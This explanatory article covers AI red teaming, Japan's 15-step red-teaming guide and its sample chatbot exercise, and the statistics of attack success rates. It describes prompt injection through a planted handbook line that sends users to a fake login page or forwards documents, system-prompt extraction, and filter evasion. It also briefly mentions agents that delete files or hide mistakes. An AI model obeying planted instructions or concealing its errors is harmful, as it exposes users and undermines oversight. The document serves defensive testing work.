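# Red teaming and internal governance at organisations that develop AI systems

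## What red teaming an AI system means

Red teaming an AI system means testing it from an attacker's point of view to find where its safeguards fail. The testers, called the red team, try to make the system do what its builders meant to prevent, such as leaking a secret or writing a phishing e-mail. The practice comes from the military and computer security. Companies that build AI now use it widely, and governments have begun to publish guidance on it.

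A company might give its staff a chatbot that answers questions about internal documents. When an employee types a question, a search component fetches passages that look relevant, and a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text) uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the employee never sees, which might tell it not to discuss salaries. Filters may screen both the question and the answer.

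A red team would start with direct prompt injection, which is typing text meant to override the system prompt. A tester might tell the model to play a character who has no rules, or write a banned word in code so that the filter misses it. The tester may also try to extract the system prompt, because anyone who knows the exact instructions can write a better attack on them.

An attack can also come through the documents a system retrieves, which is harder for users to notice. For example, someone who can edit the staff handbook could add a line telling the model to send readers to a fake login page. When a colleague later asks about holiday allowance, the search fetches the handbook and the answer includes the fake link. The colleague has done nothing unusual and has no reason to be suspicious. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) calls this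 indirect prompt injection. The institute red teamed a document-retrieval system of this kind itself and used the experience to revise the guide. A red team would also want to know whether anyone at the company notices the planted line and how they respond.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, brought the idea into computing in the 1980s by having evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s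 organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to do much the same work.

In military usage, "red team" has always meant more than a stand-in for an enemy. The Defense Science Board's report to the US defence secretary, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), recommended that the term also include devil's advocates and independent senior advisers. In each case, an organisation appoints people to challenge its own plans and assumptions.

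From earlier forms of red teaming, AI companies mostly adopted the practice of having someone play the enemy. OpenAI has used external red teaming, done by people who are not its employees, since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then.

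Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming has lost part of its original purpose. It began as a method for questioning a plan, including whether to build the thing at all, and AI firms use it to look for flaws in a model they have already built. The Defense Science Board's list supports them on the older, wider meaning. But the board also counted attacks on computer systems as red teaming, two decades before ChatGPT, so the narrow use has precedent too. The narrow use answers fewer questions, and a company that red teams a finished chatbot still needs a separate process to decide whether the chatbot should have access to the salary files.

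### Three official definitions

The Japanese institute defines red teaming as a method to check "the effectiveness of response structure and countermeasures for AI Safety" in light of how attackers operate. The definition requires an attacker, meaning someone who intends to abuse or destroy the system. "Response structure" includes the people who have to notice an attack and deal with it. The institute's concept of AI safety covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security and physical harm, so an attack that gets a recruitment assistant to sort applicants by nationality would count as a finding. The same sorting would fall outside the definition if nobody had attacked the assistant. The institute's guide covers only systems that include a large language model.

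President Biden's order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines red teaming more loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The work "often" takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developer, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do it "most often". Adversarial methods are therefore usual but not required, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, pointed out when it compared the order with the usual security definitions. The flaws that count include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and limitations. The definition does not cover the organisation's ability to respond, or what happens to a flaw after it is found.

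President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025), but its wording is still in use. Ahmad and colleagues quote the definition in full in OpenAI's paper, and Majumdar and colleagues, writing after the revocation, use a working definition that follows it closely.

The third text, TS 42119-7, is a draft on AI red teaming. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) registered the project in April 2025. Its scope covers every type of AI system, whereas the Japanese guide covers only language models. It also includes reporting findings and integrating red teaming throughout a system's life cycle. Definitions are on the list of contents, but the scope statement contains none. The statement mentions "attack vectors", the routes an attacker might take, which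 suggests that the drafters have an attacker in mind. It leaves open whether red teaming must involve an attacker, a point on which the Japanese and American texts differ.

The stricter reading is useful in practice because it separates the finding that nobody the company hired could break in from the finding that the system behaves well when left alone. A company that calls both red teaming can easily report one and let readers assume the other.

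### Neighbouring kinds of test

Penetration testing is the practice closest to AI red teaming. A penetration tester breaks into a computer system with the owner's permission, usually within an agreed list of targets and with the defenders forewarned. A penetration test of the document chatbot would turn up unpatched servers and weak passwords. An AI red team looks for those too. The Japanese institute treats AI red teaming as an extension of conventional security red teaming and includes attacks on flaws in the surrounding software. But an AI red team also tests the model, which an attacker can manipulate with ordinary sentences, and software patches do little to prevent that.

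A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that anyone can compare one model with another, but whoever writes it has to know in advance what to test for. Ahmad and colleagues therefore consider human red teamers most useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Others got sexually explicit pictures past DALL-E's defences with "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones. Someone writing test questions beforehand would probably not have thought of either. Once testers have found such a failure, OpenAI can turn it into an automated check, similar to a benchmark, and run it on every later model.

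Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do in a harmful field, such as weapons biology or hacking, without its safeguards. A red team attacks those safeguards. The two results need to be interpreted together, because how much a weakness in the safeguards matters depends on how dangerous the model would be without them.

An auditor checks whether an organisation follows a set of rules, mostly by interviewing staff and reading records, which can include red-team reports. The auditor can confirm that a company ran its yearly red-team test on schedule without learning whether its chatbot leaks information.

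Bug bounties differ from red teaming mainly in who chooses what to test. A red team follows a plan, whereas a company running a bug bounty offers money to any outsider who reports a flaw and lets them look wherever they please. The company may therefore receive forty reports about the login page and none about the document search. The two can overlap, though, and Ahmad and colleagues count public contests for bounty prizes as one of the places where red teaming can happen.

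All of these are part of the broader practice of testing software and AI. Majumdar and colleagues cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA for the view that red teaming is a subset of such testing. A companion ISO/IEC draft on judging the quality of text-generating systems includes red teaming as one of its assessment methods.

### Hard cases

A script that sends the same five hundred attack prompts to a chatbot every night is a red-teaming tool if a red team wrote the prompts for that chatbot. If a company downloaded the prompts and runs them on every product, the script is a safety benchmark. Both the Japanese institute and OpenAI accept automated red teaming, but when a fixed script runs, nobody reads a partly successful answer and thinks of a better question, which is most of what a real attacker does. The institute also warns that standard evaluation tools alone are not enough to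 confirm that countermeasures are adequate.

Ahmad and colleagues use the term "external red teaming" for work in which scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models dealt with laboratory safety. A biologist who tests a model for dangerous advice could be doing any of three things. Grading the protocols of a model without safeguards is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Posing as a student, splitting a forbidden request into innocent pieces and continuing after a refusal is red teaming. Checking whether the model tells an honest technician to mix the wrong chemicals is reliability testing. The American definition would count all three as red teaming because it covers limitations as well as misuse, but only the second clearly counts under the Japanese one.

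The last case has no attacker. A tester gives a model an ordinary task, such as tidying a shared folder, and watches whether it deletes files it should have kept or hides a mistake. The American wording about "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" clearly covers this, and OpenAI's red teamers did examine power-seeking behaviour in GPT-4. Under the Japanese definition, it is a different kind of safety evaluation. That seems the better description, because any problem would come from the model itself and defences against outsiders would not remove it. The test becomes red teaming if the tester plants a misleading instruction in the folder to see whether the model obeys.

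### What the team tests and what it knows

Testers can work at three levels. At model level they question the language model with no product around it, and might learn that it writes phishing e-mails on request. At system level they attack the whole chatbot, including the model, system prompt, document search, filters and access rights. The Japanese institute insists on this level because many companies do not run the language model themselves but use another firm's over the internet. Even if that firm has tested its model thoroughly, the handbook attack would still work, because the weakness lies in how the chatbot treats fetched text.

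The agent level begins when the model can act through tools. Give the chatbot permission to send e-mail, and the planted line in the handbook no longer has to fool a reader; it can have the model forward the documents to the attacker directly. Majumdar and colleagues add that some faults appear only when agents work with people or with other agents, so that testing each part alone will miss them. (They also use "system" more broadly than most, to cover everything from the first idea for a product to its retirement.)

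The results of red teaming also depend on the stage of development at which the system is tested. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it is awkward to use and does not behave like the product. The released version has all the safeguards, including the monitoring that catches abusive accounts, but the public already has access to it.

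Another choice is how much to tell the testers. In black-box testing, they get only an employee's login, with no prior knowledge of how the system works inside. In white-box testing, they know enough to target their attacks, including the system prompt, the filter rules, the layout of the document store and possibly the numerical weights that make up the model. The Japanese institute uses "gray-box" for the range in between. A black-box test imitates an outsider well, but the team may spend its two weeks finding out what a white-box team could read on the first morning. Extra knowledge can also make attacks more effective. The institute notes that evasion attacks, in which small changes to an input cause a wrong output, succeed more often when the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. A company that rents its model from someone else usually cannot give its testers those parameters,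 so the way it built the product limits the tests it can run.

### Why findings need an owner

Suppose the red team shows that the handbook attack works, and the chatbot is due to launch on Monday. The chatbot's developers think whoever controls editing rights on the handbook should fix the problem. The personnel department controls those rights but has never heard of prompt injection. Unless someone is responsible for settling this, the report is filed away and the chatbot launches with the flaw.

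Internal governance means the rules within an organisation about who decides, who checks, who must be told and who can stop a release. It includes escalation, which means passing a serious finding to someone with the authority to act on it. According to the Defense Science Board, the usual reasons red teams fail include being too far from the decision and being "captured" by the bureaucracy they are supposed to challenge. Its best example of a team that avoided these problems was a US Navy programme that had been looking for weaknesses in American missile submarines since the early 1970s. That team answered directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's chain of command and could order corrections. The board relied on its members' experience and a handful of cases rather than measurements, but the mechanism is clear enough to apply to AI developers.

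For AI, Majumdar and colleagues ask for a process that tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not broken something else. Otherwise, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect a company to fix everything. After reading about the handbook attack, a manager may accept the risk because only three trusted people can edit the handbook, and can answer for that decision later. The Japan AI Safety Institute likewise advises companies to make red teaming part of their overall management system.

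### The bodies involved

The organisation that builds a model or system is its developer, and the one that offers it to users is its provider. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT. The company with the document chatbot may be only the provider of the chatbot its staff use, while the developer is another organisation that knows far more about the model.

Several kinds of public and semi-public body are also involved, and the Japanese guide draws on most of them. It takes its definition of an AI system from business guidelines that two ministries issued, one for internal affairs and communications and one for the economy, and its definition of a large language model from a research institute, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. An AI safety institute published the guide. Such institutes are government-backed bodies that test AI systems or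 write guidance on testing them, and some now go by other names. Standards bodies such as ISO, or TC260 in China, issue technical documents that their members have agreed on.

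## How official guides say a red-teaming exercise should run

Japan's official guide divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps, from the first budget request to the check that repairs have worked. The Japan AI Safety Institute published it in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, mainly to give companies more practical help planning and carrying out attacks. Version 1.10 consists of a main text, an annex that explains each step, and sample documents from an exercise on a document-retrieval system. The English translation refers readers to the Japanese original, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), for accuracy.

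The steps are meant for a company testing a whole system before release. A company that tests only one part, or retests a system already in use, can drop or change some of them.

### The fifteen steps

Four groups take part in the exercise. The project team includes the manager responsible for developing or providing the system. The red team has attack planners, who design and carry out the attacks, and experts such as data scientists or people who know the business. For a healthcare system, the experts might be doctors, pharmacists or medical lawyers. The information security, information systems and risk management departments help at several points. Executives approve the exercise at the start and the repairs at the end.

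| Step | Who leads | What results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to hold the exercise and form the red team | The manager or the security or systems department proposes; executives decide | Proposal |
| 2. Find money, people and tools | Manager | Confirmed budget and team; contract with any outside testers |
| 3. Plan | Red team | Red-teaming plan |
| 4. Prepare the test environment | Red team with the manager | Test accounts; notice to affected departments |
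| 5. Confirm the escalation route | Red team | Agreed route for urgent problems |
| 6. Develop risk scenarios | Attack planners with all the other groups except executives | List of risk scenarios |
| 7. Develop attack scenarios | Attack planners | List of attack scenarios |
| 8. Carry out the attacks | Attack planners | Written procedures and their results |
| 9. Keep records | Red team | Logs and screenshots |
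| 10. Clean up | Red team | Notice that the attacks are over |
| 11. Analyse the results | Attack planners | Shared view of causes and likely damage |
| 12. Report the results | Attack planners; others check the facts | Results report |
| 13. Assess the business impact | Manager | Final report |
| 14. Plan and make repairs | Manager; executives approve | Improvement plan |
| 15. Follow up | Manager; executives review | Progress reports; a retest if necessary |

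The first process, steps 1 to 5, covers planning and preparation. The second, steps 6 to 10, covers the attacks, and the third covers reporting and improvement.

### Planning and preparation

The proposal in step 1 lists the threats to the system, the people needed and the likely cost. A company without enough skilled attackers on staff can hire an outside firm, but its testers will probably see confidential material. The institute therefore recommends a contract that sets security rules, bans subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests a clause on legal liability, because a test attack can cause damage.

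To write the plan, the attack planners collect diagrams of the system and trace how information moves between the language model and everything connected to it. They need to know where the model's output goes, which sources it reads, and where its training data came from. Where the output goes strongly affects how much harm an attack can do. A successful attack on a model that only summarises text for a human reader may produce an offensive or false summary, but the same kind of attack could delete a database if another program runs the model's output as a command.

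The planners also sort the components by origin, which largely determines how much the testers can know about each. One exercise may combine white-box tests of the document search with black-box tests of a rented model. Commercial licences can rule out some attacks. For example, a team should not flood a rented model with requests, because doing so might slow the service for the supplier's other customers.

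The company should also decide before the exercise starts how much proof it wants. The team can point out that an attack might work, collect evidence that it would, or carry it out in full. This matters because two reports that both mention a "vulnerability" can rest on quite different levels of proof.

A red team can attack the live system or a separate copy. Attacking the live system gives the most realistic results but may slow it down or stop it. If the system learns from what users type, hostile prompts could also change its behaviour after the test, and the institute advises the parties to discuss beforehand how far they can restore it. Testing a copy is safer, but the copy may not respond as the live system does.

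In step 4 the red team obtains its accounts and access keys, and warns the departments that the attacks might affect. Security software is likely to raise many alarms during the exercise, so the institute allows the team to ask staff to switch off some monitoring temporarily or to ignore the alerts. This is sensible for a live service, but staff who have agreed to ignore alerts cannot show how they would respond to a real attack, and the institute's definition of red teaming includes the organisation's response. The results report should still record whether operators could have detected each successful attack, though this is a narrower question than how they would have responded.

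Step 5 covers what to do if something goes wrong. Many companies can use their existing escalation procedure for security incidents, but it helps to add rules for when to halt the exercise and how to restore the system. A real attack may also happen during the exercise, and staff could mistake it for part of the test. If the testers find a serious and urgent weakness, they should tell the people concerned at once instead of waiting for the report.

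### Why risk scenarios come first

A risk scenario describes a harm that could come to the particular system being tested, such as an employee reading colleagues' salaries through the chatbot. An attack scenario describes how someone might cause that harm, specifying the environment, the entry point and the combination of techniques. No team can try every way of phrasing a request to a language model, so the institute's guide starts with the harm and bases the tests on the actual risk.

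A team that began by choosing attacks would probably favour the ones it already knew. It would also have little use for people outside computer security. Most people in a risk department can't write a prompt injection, but the department can estimate what a leaked salary file would cost the company.

In step 6, the attack planners first identify weak spots and the kinds of attack that might exploit them. The security and systems departments and the data scientists then judge whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread. Finally, the manager, the risk department and experts on the business work out what that damage would mean for the company and its users. Everyone can revise an earlier answer.

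The institute's example is a model that writes operating-system commands for another program to run. The attack planners would notice that a hostile prompt might make that program run any command. The technical departments would recognise that this could destroy or stop the whole system. The business side would add lost sales, a damaged reputation and perhaps a shareholder lawsuit. The group then keeps the scenarios that seem most likely to succeed or would do the most harm.

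The institute lists seven concerns for the group to consider in risk scenarios: harmful output, false or manipulative information, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness, meaning stable behaviour when the input is unusual. The company decides how high a standard the system needs to meet on each. For instance, a chatbot that never handles personal data does not need a high standard of privacy protection.

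The institute's definition of red teaming requires an attacker, but in practice its method also includes some accidents. The main text mentions the risk that an ordinary user receives harmful information by mistake. Two scenarios in the institute's exercise also start by accident, one with an administrator's error and the other with garbled input.

In step 7 the attack planners turn each risk into one or more attack scenarios. They look at three points on the path through the system:

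1. Hostile input has to get past the first filters, or the attacker has to plant it in a source that the model reads.
2. The model has to produce the harmful output.
3. The output has to get past the last filters and do some damage.

An attack that succeeds at one point may fail at the next. For example, a model might reveal a colleague's address, but the output filter might remove it. If the company tests the three points separately, it learns which defence held, which a single pass or fail for the whole system would not show.

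The team ranks the attack scenarios and checks them for legal, ethical and social problems before deciding which to run. If the team has to abandon an attack because of one of these problems, but the risk behind it is serious, the institute suggests still recording that risk in the report.

### Tools, people and AI agents

Step 8 starts with the language model alone. Automated tools send it many stored attack prompts, most of them unrelated to the company's product. The aim is to learn which types of attack the model is weak against. The tools the institute lists include PyRIT from Microsoft, Garak from NVIDIA and Inspect from the British AI safety institute.

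Such tools are fast, and a team can repeat exactly the same test later. But they mostly try known attacks, and they often record a failed attack as a success. The institute therefore treats their results as candidates for a specialist to check by hand. People also have to try attacks that the tools do not support, such as some that take several turns of conversation.

The team next writes attacks for the particular system. It first decides what output would cause problems downstream, then looks for an input that would produce it. An attack may include actions other than typing, such as placing a false document in the knowledge base. Different attack scenarios often share a first step, such as getting the model to ignore its system prompt, so the earlier tests on the model save much repetition.

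Finally, the testers attack the whole system. They start with the prepared attacks, read the answers, and adjust the wording or try something else. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on a later attempt. The institute advises testers to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to try.

AI agents can help in this part of the work. A tester gives the agent a goal and a strategy, and the agent writes the attack prompts. According to the institute, agents make the work more efficient and sometimes suggest attacks an expert would not have thought of. They also need a fair amount of tuning by someone who understands them. The institute's annex shows agents working alongside human testers after the automated scan. That arrangement dates from March 2025, and a team with stronger agents might now give them more of the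 work.

The institute has good reason to combine the three methods, because the automated tools reveal weaknesses in the model but cannot show whether a weakness matters in a given product. That depends on what the model can read, who sees its answers and which programs act on them. A human tester who knows the system can follow an attack from what the model reads to the people and programs that receive its answers.

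### From results to repairs

The testers keep the logs from their tools. When they attack by hand, they can route their traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that stores each prompt. They also take screenshots of successful attacks. These records serve as evidence and help the company repeat the attacks after it has made repairs. After the exercise, the team asks the relevant departments to restore any defences that were relaxed and to close the test accounts, since a forgotten account would leave the system less secure than before.

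After the exercise, the attack planners write a results report, which lists the scenarios, the test conditions and the routes of attack. For each successful attack, it gives the prompt and the answer, why the attack counted as a success, and the risk to the system. The manager and other departments check this report for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, which adds the likelihood of a real attack, the business impact and possible fixes.

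The institute separates the results report from the final report to keep the first focused on facts. A manager who thinks a leak hardly matters can argue this in the final report, but the results report still records that the leak occurred. One weakness is that the person responsible for the system writes the version meant for executives, who receive it only "if necessary".

The improvement plan ranks repairs by urgency and risk. A company might block one kind of request today, add a better filter next month and redesign access rights later. The institute recommends combining measures that prevent attacks with others that detect them and limit the damage, since no single filter is reliable. It also advises managers to consider changing working practices, which can be more effective than software. For example, having a second person approve every edit may be enough to keep a planted line out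 of a staff handbook.

Executives approve the plan and later review its progress. To confirm a repair, staff can check the settings, read the documentation or run the attack again. The institute lets the company choose the method, but only running the attack again shows directly whether it still works.

The company should also repeat red teaming after release, both at regular intervals and after important changes, such as a new system prompt, further training of the model or a new type of threat. It does not always need to run a full exercise and can instead test one part of the system at a time or focus on a single kind of attack.

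### The institute's own exercise

*AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, includes a sample final report written in the form a company would use for its own management. The report covers the institute's trial of its method on a chatbot that employees used for security-related work and that drew its answers from an internal knowledge base. The chatbot was already in use and had basic filters that checked for banned words. The information to protect was company know-how and personal data.

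The report lists 17 people, identified by letters. Six belonged to the project team and eight to the red team, including five attack planners and two experts. The other three came from the security, systems and risk departments. That is a large group for one internal chatbot, and a small company would have to give some people several roles.

The team first decided how well the chatbot needed to perform on each safety concern. It set a high standard for controlling harmful output but made an exception for information about hacking techniques. Security staff sometimes need to know how a technique works, so a filter that blocked the whole subject would make the chatbot useless to them. They did not need pornography or information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

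Fairness received a low rating because the answers did not go directly to customers. This reasoning is rather weak, as a chatbot can also mislead employees about one another. The rating mattered because the team gave low-rated concerns less weight when it chose its scenarios.

**Choosing the scenarios.** The group developed seven risk scenarios:

- a hostile prompt makes the system leak secrets or misbehave
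- someone puts false data into the knowledge base
- a flood of demanding requests stops the service
- the system produces harmful answers
- a user reads documents without permission because the chatbot's access rights differ from the user's own
- an administrator uploads a confidential document by mistake
- garbled or unexpected input makes the system unstable

The team dropped the scenario about mismatched access rights because it considered the attack hard to carry out. The test environment did not manage access rights, so there was no mismatch to exploit. This decision follows from the scoring method, but it means the team excluded a scenario because a safeguard was missing. The problem reappeared in another form when the team later found that the chatbot handled confidential documents like any others.

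Before the attacks began, the team assumed that an employee had accidentally put a confidential document into the knowledge base and that an attacker had added a poisoned one. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it set these conditions so that attacks could succeed. The testers could therefore learn whether the chatbot would expose a misfiled document, but not how often employees misfile documents or how easily an attacker could get a poisoned one into the knowledge base.

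The team developed three attack scenarios for each of the seven risks and wrote 70 procedures for the 21 scenarios. It ran 61 of these procedures after dropping the scenario on access rights. During the exercise, it also ran 12 reworked procedures and 27 new ones. Separately, it tested the language model by itself with about 10,000 stored prompts.

Seven procedures succeeded or may have succeeded. One used questions to gather information in stages, one used layered instructions to lead the model towards harmful content, and one falsely claimed official authority. Two searched the general knowledge base for documents that did not belong there. One overrode the system prompt, and another may have extracted part of it.

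The team had prepared four of the seven attacks before the exercise. One was a reworked version of a prepared attack, and the testers devised the other two during the exercise. These two targeted the system prompt and provided the only evidence that the chatbot might reveal its standing instructions. This supports the institute's advice to treat prepared attacks as a starting point, although a single exercise cannot show how much improvisation usually adds.

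The poisoned document had less effect than one might expect. None of the seven entries describes the chatbot passing on a planted falsehood. One procedure from the false-data scenarios did succeed, but the risk the report draws from it is the discovery of misfiled secrets.

**Writing up the findings.** The report groups the seven results into three vulnerabilities. Users could make the chatbot ignore its system prompt, the chatbot failed to filter out documents marked as confidential, and it might disclose part of the system prompt. The team rated the first two as medium risks and the third as low. It found nothing that required emergency action and described the system as generally robust.

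The ratings depend heavily on how the company used the chatbot. One attack showed that encoded text could pass the output filter, which might let a harmful command through. But no other program ran the chatbot's output, so the command would have had no effect, and employees reviewed the text before any customer saw it. According to the report, the risk could grow if the company changes or extends the system. If the company connected the chatbot to software that acts on its answers, for example, it would need to assess the finding again.

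For the first vulnerability, the report proposes separating the system prompt more clearly from what the user types. To deal with confidential documents, the company could check files on upload for labels such as "internal only", including in scanned pages, and limit access by level of secrecy. For the third vulnerability, the system could detect and block requests for its instructions.

These are mostly technical repairs. The report's space for changes to working procedures is blank for two of the three vulnerabilities. For the third, it proposes checks on who may open a document, which also require software. The main text recommends considering organisational measures, and an obvious one here was to have a second person check documents before they enter the knowledge base.

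In the main text, the institute says that companies need to fix even weaknesses that cause no direct harm, such as the exposure of a system's inner workings, because attackers can use them to prepare something worse. But under the sample report's scoring, the low rating means that the current system needs no action. The report proposes repairs anyway, so a manager could reasonably cite it to justify either making repairs or doing nothing.

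The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the exercise had limits. The team looked for possible weaknesses and did not always prove that an attack would fully work. It did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true. The institute does not claim that the exercise covered enough scenarios or guarantee that the system has no other flaws. The exercise is most useful as a worked example of the method, including the awkward choices that people must make when they apply it.

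### What the guide covers and omits

For ordinary security testing, the institute's guide refers readers to SP 800-115, a technical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For ideas about where a system might be weak, it recommends a list of ten common vulnerabilities in language-model applications from OWASP, a group that publishes advice on software security. A company that follows the 15 steps will therefore still need specialist knowledge from elsewhere.

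The guide covers only systems that include a language model, but its 2025 revision added examples of attacks that use images. For instance, an attacker might put forbidden words in a picture so that a text filter does not catch them.

The guide discusses AI agents mainly as tools for testers, but it also covers part of what makes an agent dangerous when it is the system being tested. The institute tells companies to check whether plug-ins have more permissions than they need, and it works through an example in which another program runs a model's commands. The guide does not discuss agents that carry out a long series of actions or work with other agents. The three-point path from input to model to output fits a chatbot well, but the output of one agent action becomes the input of the next. Testers would have to follow the path many times, and the guide gives no method for doing so.

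The guide also offers little on the risks particular to frontier models. Its sample report lists weapons as a subject the chatbot should not discuss. The guide includes no step for measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether people could lose control of the model. This is understandable in a guide for companies that often build products on another firm's model. But it means a developer of frontier models could complete all 15 steps without examining the dangers that worry governments most.

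The institute is mainly concerned that a test might disrupt the live service or that the test report might help an attacker. Its guide does not explain how to keep a capable agent inside the test environment, and it sets no minimum number of attempts, testers or days. The lack of minimums lets a small company use the guide, but it also allows a very brief exercise to nominally follow every step.

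Some of these gaps may reflect the age of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). The institute has promised further revisions because AI is changing quickly, but version 1.10 is still the latest on its page for the guide.

| Subject | What the Japanese guide covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Systems with a language model; some attacks through images | Detailed treatment of other AI systems |
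| Agents | Commands that other programs run; permissions of plug-ins; agents as testing tools | Long series of actions; several agents working together |
| Frontier risks | Control of harmful answers | Measurement of dangerous capabilities; loss of human control |
| Quality of answers | False information caused by an attack; stability under strange input | General checks of whether answers are true |
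| Amount of testing | Repeated attempts; success criteria set in advance | Minimum number of attempts, testers or days |
| Test environment | Protection of the live service; restoration of settings; careful handling of reports | Containment of a capable agent |
| Repairs | Priorities, approval by executives and follow-up | A compulsory retest after each repair |

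## What a red-team result shows

In the Japan AI Safety Institute's exercise, seven of 100 attack procedures succeeded or may have succeeded. This 7% is a poor estimate of how often the system would fail under real attacks, because the testers wanted to find flaws and had no reason to try attacks in the proportions that real attackers would.

### Finding a flaw and measuring how common it is

A red team that gets a chatbot to leak one salary file has proved that the chatbot can leak such files. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof". This kind of red teaming needs no statistics, and it can reveal problems that nobody had thought of counting.

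A company that wants to know whether a new filter works, or which of two models is harder to attack, needs a rate. The usual one is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total. This rate describes only the attempts made unless the team can say what wider set of attacks they represent. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare this to a drug trial, in which researchers use survival among participants to estimate survival among patients in general.

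The scope of the draft international standard on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, lists objectives and methods but leaves open whether a red team should estimate how common a flaw is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers measurement in a separate draft, AI 800-2 (January 2026), on automated benchmarks for language models.

### What a clean test can rule out

When a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero, because 300 attempts can easily miss an attack that rarely works. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 would fail with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. For n attempts with no successes, the bound is about 3/n, so 30 attempts give a bound of about 10%.

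Attackers rarely stop after one try, so even a 1% success rate per attempt can be a serious risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A system can withstand 300 test attempts and still be one that an attacker with 100 tries would probably break. For that attacker's chance of success to be below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. A team would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a success to show that.

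Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because attackers read a refusal, work out which word caused it and try again. Once a prompt works, they can reuse it or post it online, and the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. For a skilled attacker, 63% may be much too low. It may also be too high, since a provider that closes accounts after ten suspicious prompts will stop many people before they reach a hundred.

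A red team's own attempts may not be independent either. If the testers reword one idea 300 times, they learn mostly about that idea, and 3/n will make the system look safer than it is.

Two very different systems can also have the same average attack success rate of 1%. In one, every attack prompt works once in a hundred tries. In the other, one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker will probably break the first system just by retrying any prompt, while an attacker with the right prompt will break the second immediately.

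Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They sampled 49 answers per request at each of many settings, some of which made the answers more random. At most settings, about 20% of answers were harmful. But more randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that otherwise had almost none, so the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose considerably.

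### One attempt or several hundred

Published attack success rates often measure the share of goals achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A researcher can then raise the rate by allowing more tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an older method called GCG. The new method was counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while GCG was allowed one answer per goal. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

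The Microsoft researchers then tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with increased randomness, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison of 17, which also allowed about 50 tries, had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

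Anyone reading an attack success rate should therefore check how many tries it is based on. Even with the same number of tries, the result may vary between sessions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a score may not be reproducible and suggest repeating the whole run to get a rough benchmark.

### Who decides what counts as a success

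People can read a few hundred answers and decide which are harmful. For ten thousand, a team usually gives most of the work to another language model, called a judge. A judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing some harmful answers and flagging some harmless ones. The rate it reports is, on average:

(share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it flags × (1 − true rate))

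When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real failures that a judge catches. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the measured failure rate will be almost 6%. About 85% of the flagged answers will be false alarms.

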